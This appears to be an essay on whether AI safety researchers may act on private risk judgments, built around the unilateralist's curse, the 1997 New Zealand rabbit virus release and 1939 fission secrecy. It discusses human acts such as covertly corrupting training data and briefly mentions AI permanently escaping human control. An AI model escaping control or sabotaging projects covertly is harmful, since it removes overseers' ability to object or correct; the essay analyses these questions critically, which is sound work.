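# Should AI safety researchers act on their own judgment of risk without a public mandate?

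## The question and the kinds of action at stake

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of them, and some of the engineers and executives who build the systems, think that harm could include human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. A few people in that position could take drastic action without asking anybody, and the question is whether they may. It has no single answer, because "acting on one's own judgment" covers both resigning and wrecking a computer system, and a reason that justifies the first may not justify the second.

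### Three terms

A *private risk judgment* is an estimate of danger that one person or a small group holds and that no public body has yet tested or accepted. A tenant who sees a crack under her balcony and decides that the balcony will fall has made a private risk judgment. If a structural engineer who lives upstairs agrees with her, the engineer's judgment is also private until an inspector examines the balcony. "Private" implies nothing about the quality of the estimate, and the engineer may well know more about cracks than the inspector does.

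*Unilateral action* means doing something that has large effects on others without the agreement of the people affected, or of the others who could have done it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a sports team planning a surprise party for its coach. One player thinks it would be more fun if the coach knew, and lets it slip. Any of the players could have done this alone. Their example with larger effects is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

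Blocking something can be unilateral too, as when one country vetoes a resolution that the rest of a council wants. Building something can also be unilateral, since a company that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on strangers who never agreed to it, even if its motives are good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for the reasoning of developers who race to build advanced AI because they trust their rivals' precautions less than their own. The ethics of acting alone therefore applies to safety-minded people who build AI as much as to those who want to stop them.

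A *public mandate* is authority to decide for others that comes from law, an accountable office, a vote or the informed consent of the people affected. A surgeon may operate on a patient's knee because the patient agreed to it. Operating on a sleeping stranger would be assault, even if the surgeon were just as skilled and the stranger needed the operation. Mandates also have limits. Consent to knee surgery does not cover the hip, and a chief executive's legal power over a company's staff and computers does not by itself extend to everyone the company's product might harm.

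### The acts, ordered by what they impose

The table runs from the acts that leave other people's choices almost untouched to those that take the choice away.

| Act | What it imposes on others | Open or secret | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining work | Very little; a colleague can usually take over the task | Open to a manager, seldom to the public | Yes |
| Resigning | The loss of one person's labour and knowledge | Open, though the reasons may stay private | Partly; the employer may not take the person back |
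| Speaking publicly | Attention, perhaps alarm; listeners can disagree | Open | The words stay out, but anyone can answer them |
| Disclosing confidential information | Loss of control over a secret, and danger if the information is itself harmful | The content comes out; the source may stay hidden | No |
| Withholding a result or model | Loss of a benefit, or of a chance to prepare | Either; often secret | Mostly, by releasing it later; the lost time is gone |
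| Removing a leader | A change in who takes every later decision | Usually planned in secret, then announced | Sometimes |
| Covertly obstructing a project | Defeat of a decision that others think they are still making | Secret | Sometimes, if someone finds out |
| Covertly changing other people's circumstances | A new condition of life that they cannot refuse | Secret | Often not |

The ordering is rough and compares typical cases at similar stakes. Leaking a weapon design clearly affects the world more than leaving a minor result unpublished.

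People who decline work or resign withdraw only their own labor. People who speak out add a claim to public debate and leave the audience to decide how to respond. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, did both in September 2026, when he left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives; his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Key members of staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Employees can also act on their own judgment by asking for a public decision. Two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support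 an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Disclosure goes further because the information usually belongs, in law, to someone else. The best-known form is whistleblowing, in which an insider reveals wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, describe it as breaking a duty of secrecy for the public good, possibly anonymously, to prompt an investigation rather than to end secrecy altogether. The effect depends largely on who receives the information, since a regulator can keep it confidential, while telling a conference makes it public. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine scientists who accidentally create an HIV variant that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon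 spread everywhere. Philosophers have not settled whether to presume that disclosure is wrong. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that people who demand a justification from whistleblowers are treating disclosure as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, while the harsh treatment that whistleblowers often suffer suggests that disclosure is good but more than duty requires.

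Withholding a result stands lower in the table than the mildest acts, even though the person who withholds does nothing, because the people who would have used the result lose it without a say. If nobody has told them that it exists, they cannot even complain. An announced delay is much milder. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off its next model's pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) until at least January 2027, and that its chief executive had announced the delay publicly, citing safety and security. Customers and critics could respond, and the company could resume training.

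Removing a leader is a mixed case. Directors who dismiss a chief executive may have the legal right to do it, which gives them a mandate inside the company. But one vote in a closed meeting can change how a company with a billion users weighs safety against speed for years.

In a case of covert obstruction, an engineer might secretly corrupt the data for a training run so that the model fails. The engineer's colleagues still believe the decision is theirs, and they cannot answer the engineer's argument because they have not heard it. The last row of the table covers actions that target people's bodies, surroundings or beliefs rather than a project. One example is the release of a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Biologists might one day use gene drives to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. A biologist who released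 such mosquitoes without telling anyone would alter the environment of millions of people and could not recapture the insects.

Secrecy alone does not make an act wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* treats publicity, non-violence and fidelity to law as less central to civil disobedience than people sometimes assume, though writers often list them among its defining features. A whistleblower may have to stay anonymous to keep a job. But secrecy removes a check on the act, because nobody can object in time and, if it goes wrong, nobody knows whom to ask about it.

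### Correct, entitled, and good as a general practice

Arguments about acting alone tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether the judgment is correct, that is, whether the balcony will fall or the model is as dangerous as the researcher thinks. Evidence about balconies and models helps answer this, as does evidence about the reliability of the person judging.

Whether a person is right about a risk and whether they are entitled to act on it are separate questions. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and responds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A properly conducted trial can convict an innocent person, and the jailer still has a duty not to open the cell on a private hunch. A vigilante can be right about who committed a murder and still do wrong by carrying out the sentence.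 The jury's authority comes partly from a procedure that tends to get verdicts right, but a wrong verdict does not remove that authority.

Estlund thinks the question can be answered. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he grants that some people can legitimately be boss, and denies only that "because I know best" is a good enough reason. He argues that a claim to rule must be acceptable to everyone whose outlook is not disqualified, as a crazy or vicious one would be, and that such people can doubt who the experts are. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that someone who truly does know best has a better claim than a majority has merely from its numbers. The two were arguing about governments, which issue commands, while a researcher who sabotages a training run commands nobody. But the saboteur does settle a matter for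 other people, and they can fairly ask Estlund's question in response.

The third question is what would happen if everyone in a similar position did the same. A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossroads at three in the morning may be right that the road is clear, but if all drivers in a city trusted their own eyes over the signal, some would misjudge and there would be more crashes. Bostrom and his co-authors find a similar fault in unilateral action, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the person who most overrates it determines whether it is taken. The importance of the third question depends on one's moral theory. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, so for them this question comes close to deciding the matter. Others can treat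 a rule against acting alone as a guide that helps fallible people do what is right on other grounds.

The acts in the table do not all need the same justification. An engineer may refuse to work on a model even if the fear behind the refusal is mistaken, because nobody else owns the engineer's labour. An employee who plans to obstruct the model secretly has to be right about the danger, and also has to explain what gives one employee the right to decide for the rest and why others with strong opinions should not do the same.

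### The main positions

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. People can do this by deferring to the group in how they act, for instance by following existing law or the result of a vote, while still believing the group is wrong.

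A stricter position is that people should act only within their office and the law. On this view, a private judgment of risk, however well founded, is a reason to use the powers they already have and to petition people who hold other powers, but it doesn't give them new ones.

Others would have insiders speak out but not interfere. On speaking out, Bagiński and Buteau argue that people inside AI companies who fear extinction should publicly oppose the present course and favour a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board). They also argue that the companies should let them do so without retaliation.

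Finally, some hold that a person should act if the expected benefit is large enough, meaning that the good outcomes strongly outweigh the bad once each is weighted by its probability. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* leans toward this view, and draws on a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that history does not clearly favour conformity. A developer who expects to build AI more safely than the competition could make the same calculation.

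### Why AI makes the problem harder

Doctors, soldiers and engineers have long faced versions of this problem. With AI, a few companies hold much of the evidence. Employees see a model's worst behaviour first, and broad confidentiality agreements have kept some of them from describing it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they were little help to staff who feared things that no law yet forbade. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot test an employee's judgment of risk, and an employee who wants it tested has difficulty arranging that.

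The harm might also be permanent. People usually find out who was right about a danger by waiting or by learning from small accidents, but if an AI system permanently escaped human control, there would be no second attempt. That gives a worried insider a reason not to wait, but it doesn't make the insider's estimate more likely to be accurate, and drastic action on a false alarm could also do lasting damage.

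If safety researchers hold back, they leave the decision to other people who also rely on private judgment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and adds that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. That is also a private judgment of risk, but a chief executive has the authority to act on it. Amodei also asks for legislation that would put part of the decision in public hands.

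Legislation has been slow. US states have led so far, and Congress did not have three serious bills on frontier AI until the first week of December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, though one was still a discussion draft. The July statement warned that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the results. An employee who decided in December that no public body would act in time was therefore making private judgments about both the danger of a model and the speed of Congress, but had inside knowledge only of the first.

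## Why well-meaning people acting alone act too often

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a group whose members each decide alone will act too often, even if everyone wants what is best for all, judges equally well and has no bias towards optimism or pessimism. In one of their examples, any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree.

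### The model, step by step

Suppose N people could each take some action, and any one of them can do it alone. The action has a true value, V*, which counts everyone's gains and losses and is the same whoever acts. The world is better off if someone acts when V* is above zero, and worse off if someone acts when it is below zero.

Nobody knows V*, so each person estimates it. Each estimate equals V* plus an error, d, which may be positive or negative and is independent of everyone else's error. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

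Now take a harmful action, so that V* is negative. A person will act only if the error is large enough to hide the harm, which means that d must be greater than −V*. Statisticians write F(x) for the chance that an error is no bigger than x, so the chance that one person rightly holds back is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N people hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person acts is whatever remains:

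1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth, and the true value, V*, is −1. One person alone would act by mistake 15.9% of the time. In a larger group, each person's judgment is no worse, but there are more chances for someone to make that mistake. The chance that at least one person acts is 49.9% with four people, about 58% with five, and about 97% with twenty, as in the sulfate example.

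The group almost never misses a beneficial action. If V* is +1, it does so only when all five people are too pessimistic at once, which happens about once in ten thousand times. Nearly all of the group's mistakes therefore consist of taking harmful actions, even though individuals overestimate an action's value as often as they underestimate it.

The chance that someone will act depends on how harmful the action is as well as how many people could take it. If V* is −3, so that the harm is three times the size of a typical error, the chance that at least one of five people will act is below 1%. With a thousand people it is about 74%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working version of the same article, proves that the chance keeps rising towards certainty as the group grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be and the harm exceeds that limit.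 Someone is therefore much more likely to use a dangerous technique when a thousand people can copy it than when only five laboratories know it, even if the newcomers are just as careful as the five.

The problem is milder when others can undo the action, but it remains. Undoing it takes effort, the damage may come before anyone notices, and people who disagree may spend their time reversing each other's work.

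### Auctions and vetoes

Economists know the same pattern from auctions and call it the winner's curse. Suppose five people bid for a jar of coins, and each bids what they think it holds. If their guesses have a standard deviation of £10, the highest will on average be about £11.60 too high. The highest guess wins, so the winner tends to overpay, even if they are no worse than the others at guessing. But an overconfident bidder loses their own money, whereas most of the harm from an overconfident act for the common good falls on other people.

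The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a more optimistic theorem about groups. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe what happens when anyone can act alone. The highest estimate then determines whether someone acts, and it becomes less accurate as more people are added, even though the middle estimate becomes more accurate.

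The model also works in reverse. If an initiative needs everybody's cooperation, the person with the most pessimistic estimate can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of the god Baldr, whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess did not, so he stayed. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can likewise block a resolution, and they often defend a veto by appealing to the common good. The United States did so in 2011, when it vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would set back peace talks. In the model, an initiative worth +1 fails about 58% of the time when any of five members can block it.

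If any of several companies can release a dangerous model, the company that worries least about it will decide whether it is released. The same problem arises when any of several hundred engineers can secretly ruin a training run, because the engineer who worries most will decide whether to ruin it, even if the model would have been safe.

### Holding back by the right amount

Under the principle of conformity, people may still act alone, but they should hold back from acting, or from spoiling what others do, just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle.

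Where possible, the best remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. An initiative may look good to one person only because they lack a fact that someone else has. But people who could all take the same step may not know about each other. If the information is itself dangerous, as with a recipe for a virus, sharing it may be the step in dispute. And well-informed people often still disagree.

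They can also adjust their own estimates without talking to anyone. A careful bidder bids less than she thinks the jar is worth, because she will win only if her guess is the highest. Similarly, a person who could act alone should ask what the action is probably worth *given that everybody else has decided against it*. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when good and bad initiatives are equally common and the errors in people's estimates are about as large as the real differences between initiatives. If only one person can act, she should do so on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for about 1. Someone whose estimate was exactly at the cut-off, and who knew that everyone else's was below it, would expect the action to be worth nothing.

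With four people and a V* of −1, the higher cut-off reduces the chance of a harmful act from 49.9% to about 9%. But it also raises the chance that all four pass up an action worth +1 from almost nothing to about 6%. To find the right cut-off, a person has to know how many others could act and how large their errors tend to be, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people will rarely be able to calculate it.

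Their last route, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought," relies less on people's judgment. Almost any rule that gives the decision to the group, or to one member of it, will work. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, since the tallest person is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. In practice, people can follow existing laws and customs. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. Where no such rule exists, people can make one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop their work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists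 agreed on guidelines for resuming.

The people able to act could also vote on whether to act. If they can't communicate, each can try to predict the result and act only if they expect a majority in favor. This helps less than an actual vote because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

The table applies the model's assumptions to five people, with independent errors.

| Rule | Harmful action (V* = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial action (V* = +1) never happens |
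|---|---|---|
| Each acts on his or her own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 1% |

Voting works almost as well as sharing everything people know, and it demands much less because voters needn't explain themselves or change their minds. It also prevents one wildly mistaken person from swinging the result. National laws work less well when the effects cross borders, because each country decides what to permit. The most permissive country can then determine the outcome, as the most optimistic person does when individuals act alone.

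### Whether rational people would make this mistake

Some game theorists object that the people in the model are naive because they act on their first estimate, when a rational person would ask why nobody else has acted. This reasoning comes from Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who in 1998 analysed juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a rational juror should consider what she could infer about the evidence if they did.

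Imagine that 15 researchers could each publish the same paper, which is as likely to do harm as to do an equal amount of good. Each has independent, private evidence about which it will do, and this evidence is right 75% of the time. Suppose that everyone with favourable evidence plans to publish, and one of them reconsiders. Her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the other 14 must all have unfavourable evidence, and the odds against the paper being beneficial are about 1.6 million to one, so she decides not to publish.

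The others reason as she does, so they all keep quiet whatever their indications, and she learns nothing about the paper from their silence. Her only evidence is then her own indication, which is right three times in four, so she should publish after all. But the others can reason this way too, and if everyone with a favourable indication publishes, she should go back to keeping quiet. This back-and-forth ends when each researcher with a favourable indication publishes about 15% of the time, because no single researcher can then do better by publishing more or less often.

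This answers the claim that a large enough group of individuals free to act alone is bound to go wrong. The chance that at least one of the 15 publishes a harmful paper falls from about 99%, if they are naive, to about 43%, and it would stay close to 43% however many researchers joined them. That is still high, and there is now an 18% chance that nobody publishes a beneficial paper. They would make fewer mistakes if they let one researcher decide for the group, since that person would be wrong 25% of the time. Voting would be far better, since a majority of the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

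Bostrom and colleagues accept most of this, which is a version of their own advice to adjust one's estimate. The disagreement is about how often real people reason this way. Companies that bid in government auctions seem to learn to do so, but they bid repeatedly and find out what their purchases were worth. A person deciding whether to leak a document or sabotage a project usually faces the choice once, without knowing how many others have faced it and decided against acting.

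### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculations so far treat researchers' errors as independent. In a small research community, the errors may be correlated because members read the same papers, trust the same few senior people and discuss each other's estimates. If twenty researchers took their view of a danger from one influential essay, their views amount to a single estimate.

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when people make similar errors, because the most optimistic person is then not much more optimistic than the rest. If all five people in the example made exactly the same error, they would act as one person, and a harmful action would go ahead 15.9% of the time instead of 58%. If half of the variance in each person's error were common to all five, the figure would be about 41%.

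But shared errors also make votes less useful. When half the variance in the five people's errors is shared, the chance that a majority backs a harmful action rises from 3% to about 11%. When their errors are identical, it reaches 15.9%, the same as for one person deciding alone. A vote among colleagues still has some value, because majorities can tolerate a certain amount of correlation without losing accuracy, according to a result by the political scientist Krishna Ladha cited in the working paper by Bostrom and colleagues. The vote is still weaker evidence than its margin suggests, and agreement between people who seldom agree is stronger evidence.

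An AI safety researcher who asks ten colleagues about a drastic plan and finds that nine approve may have learned little about whether the plan is wise, because the nine may have been influenced by the same essay. The colleague who disagrees, or a competent outsider who has never read the essay, could be more informative than the nine. For the same reason, a community that wants to vote well gains from members who form their own estimates and then wait for the others before they act, and it should not press them to think alike.

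### The mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In the working paper, they also concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics add the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to disinfect their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. They also argue that conformity already has enough support, since dissenters risk their jobs, their friendships and sometimes their freedom.

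Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the larger number who did harm. Or past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. A third possibility, which appears only in the working paper, is that we were lucky. Centuries of scientific boldness may amount to one large bet on the benefits of knowledge rather than thousands of separate ones, and a single bet can pay off even if it was unwise.

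Some of the historical examples also fall outside the model, which concerns people who all want the common good but estimate it differently. Slaveholders opposed Tubman because they disregarded the interests of the people they enslaved. Her case shows that a person may defy a majority that is indifferent to the victims, but it offers little guidance for a researcher whose equally conscientious colleagues have looked at the same evidence and think the plan is a mistake. Semmelweis is a better example for the critics, since the doctors who rejected his advice were presumably trying to keep patients alive.

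If deference was the counterweight in the past, then how far people should apply the principle now depends on the other pressures they face. An employee who wants to warn the public about an AI system may face a confidentiality agreement, the loss of a salary and the anger of colleagues. Those pressures already discourage people from speaking, so the principle can be redundant for them, and adding it could leave the public with too few warnings. A company that wants to release a model is under pressure from investors and competitors to go ahead and has fewer other reasons for caution, so its chief executive may badly need the principle.

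Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that societies already manage the problem in many areas without anyone having heard of the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should send it on for testing even if other chemists have passed over similar compounds, because drug trials exist to catch such mistakes. Entrepreneurs may also be right to back ideas that most people think worthless, since investors and customers will stop most of the bad ones. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such filter exists, including in new technologies, weakly regulated areas, and rare disasters that institutions have had little practice handling. He gives the example of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, because the usual reviews by closely aligned colleagues were never designed for a small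 risk of catastrophe. He also thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three conditions.

Armstrong's point favours open acts over covert ones. Journalists, officials and other experts can examine a public warning and dismiss it if it is wrong. Sabotage avoids this scrutiny, so it relies entirely on the saboteur's own estimate being right.

### Who counts as a voter

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decision-making in Vietnam, to the press in 1971. He was one of a limited number of people cleared to read them, and most of the others presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed the principle and imagined a vote among everyone who could have leaked the papers, he would have had to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues find that conclusion undesirable, and suggest that the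 vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know what the papers said.

Including outsiders in a decision can be right even when nobody doubts the insiders' competence. If three people can do something that will affect millions, and two of them favour it while almost all of the millions oppose it, a vote among the three seems to leave out the people who matter most. A vote limited to those able to act can also be skewed, because people who thought the project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. For example, a vote among everyone capable of building a frontier AI system would exclude researchers who refused to learn how because they considered it too dangerous.

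But outsiders often can't vote on whether to release a secret without first hearing it. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues propose an imaginary vote instead. Insiders imagine a world in which the public knows the secret, and ask whether that public would want it released in the actual world, where it isn't known. This is coherent, but the insiders decide how the imagined public votes. Someone who already believes the public is in danger will easily imagine a public that agrees, so the method is weakest against the people it is meant to restrain.

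Choosing the group that would estimate V* most accurately would not settle the matter either, because that would mean inferring authority from expertise, which Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. People who would bear the consequences have a claim to a say, and the model leaves that claim out.

### The rabbit virus in New Zealand

In 1997 farmers in New Zealand deliberately spread rabbit calicivirus, which usually kills rabbits, after the government had refused to let it into the country. Rabbits had damaged farmland there for more than a century, and until the late 1970s government grants covered between 50% and 85% of the cost of controlling them. The government then phased the grants out. In *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an official who reviews environmental policy independently of ministers, reported that 72%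 of farms in the worst-affected areas were running cash deficits by 1991–92. Over the same period the government paid for joint research with Australia on the virus and encouraged farmers and regional councils to apply to import it.

On 2 July 1997 Peter O'Hara, deputy director-general of agriculture, turned the application down. He refused because scientists understood too little about how the disease spread, it might not work well in New Zealand, and the applicants had no adequate plan for managing it. He did not think the risks to people or other species were in themselves reasons to refuse. According to New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague*, the agriculture minister, Lockwood Smith, warned O'Hara that farmers would now probably bring the virus in illegally. The Commissioner concluded that the virus was in the country before O'Hara announced the decision, so somebody had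 apparently already smuggled it in, expecting a refusal.

Farmers bred the virus in captured rabbits, liquefied the organs in kitchen blenders and spread the liquid on bait. One of them, Donald Young, dribbled some over ten tonnes of unpoisoned feed that the regional council had left on his airstrip, and council staff unknowingly scattered it over more than 1,000 hectares. Officials confirmed the outbreak in late August and set up roadblocks, but the Otago Daily Times' *1997* reported that week that ministry staff were privately saying they could not eradicate the virus. Importing it was punishable by up to five years in prison. Smith offered people who had spread it immunity in exchange for information, and by 1999 the government had made the virus legal.

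Parkes, Norbury and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiology of rabbit haemorrhagic disease (RHD) in the South Island, New Zealand*, found that the virus cut rabbit densities by more than 90% in many places where they had been high and the disease returned every year, and by about half where they had been low. Vegetation recovered, and there was no obvious harm to people or other animals, although 17 farmers later admitted to accidentally pricking themselves with contaminated needles. By 2007, however, rabbits were showing signs of immunity and some farmers had gone back to poison, according to *Rabbits*, an entry in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. Even so, *Refining Operational Practice for Controlling Introduced European Rabbits on Agricultural Lands* credits the virus with being the main check on rabbit numbers for two decades.

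The release resembles the model in the way that matters most for officials, because many people could have smuggled in a small vial, only one of them had to, and nobody could recall the virus afterwards. Had they all followed the first conformity rule, which is to defer to existing institutions, they would have accepted the refusal.

In other respects the case fits the model badly. The farmers stood to gain personally, whereas the model is about people who act only for the common good. They had also followed the same research and heard the same encouragement from ministers, and many of their neighbours helped, so if they were wrong, they were wrong as a group rather than as lone optimists among sceptical peers. A vote among high-country farmers would probably have approved the release, but a national vote might not have. In a 1994 survey that the Commissioner cites, 51% of New Zealanders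 supported introducing the virus, but the answers also suggested that about 60% might in the end have rejected an official release. This is Ellsberg's problem with the sides reversed, since widening the electorate would have counted against the people who acted.

The official judgment that the farmers defied was also not obviously better than their own. Officials had approved earlier biological controls, including a beetle to eat heather, while admitting they couldn't predict how well these would work. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment did not dispute O'Hara's decision, but thought holding this virus to a different standard was likely to look unfair.

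The farmers and O'Hara had similar views on safety, and events have so far supported both. They disagreed more about whether the virus would work and who would manage it, and the illegal release made both problems worse. Frank Griffin, an immunologist at the University of Otago, warned at the time that the release had come in the wrong season and was too sporadic to succeed fully. He later told New Zealand Geographic that sunlight kills the virus, so some farmers who spread it on bait had in effect vaccinated their rabbits. An authorised programme could have chosen the season and the method, but the farmers had to hurry to finish before anyone caught them.

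Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action is worth the same whoever takes it, but here the farmers' secrecy lowered the value of the release, whether or not they had judged it correctly. The applicants who had asked for permission to import the virus condemned the illegal release and predicted the effects of some of the cruder methods of spreading it. The New Zealand Association of Scientists objected to legalising it afterwards, arguing that criminals should not benefit from their crimes. Anyone a New Zealand regulator turns down in future can see that the farmers kept their virus and that nobody has identified the smugglers.

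## Nuclear physicists who withheld, leaked, resigned and petitioned

In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists named fission. Each split releases energy, and if it also releases enough neutrons, they can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933 and feared that it would lead to a bomb. Over the next six years, physicists who came to share that fear acted on it in different ways. Some kept their results secret, a few passed them to the Soviet Union, one left the bomb project, and dozens petitioned the president.

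### Szilard's campaign for silence

Szilard had tried secrecy before. In the mid-1930s he patented his ideas for a chain reaction, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Weart (1976) reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and some suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

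In New York, Szilard took the idea to Enrico Fermi, Columbia University's leading nuclear physicist, who first responded "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, he said about 10%. As Szilard remembered it, Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean preparing for it.

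On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, and warned him that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. No cable came for eight weeks. Fermi also wrote to Paris that week. He said he was studying fission but didn't mention secrecy. Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

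The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but, in keeping with the principle of conformity, said he would abide by the majority and arranged for the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, however, he decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible.

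Szilard and his friends quickly recruited supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a plan to Halban, whom he knew well. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret, but he went along. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also agreed, and Szilard's circle enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*.

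Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's discovery of neutrons from uranium. He had misunderstood the discovery, since those neutrons appeared seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish anyway.

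Weart finds several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. The plan seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia, and the French had heard nothing from Fermi or Bohr in support of it. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany sooner or later, and they thought a bomb was many years away, if one was possible at all. They were right about the only kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium.

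On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to their Education Ministry and War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* dates the German project to that April and says that until 1942 the Americans mostly saw their own programme as catching up with it.

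### Why one publisher was enough

A measurement stays secret only if everyone who could make it keeps quiet, so secrecy is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. Most of the physicists Szilard's circle approached had agreed to delay publication, but the French refused, and that was enough to end the attempt.

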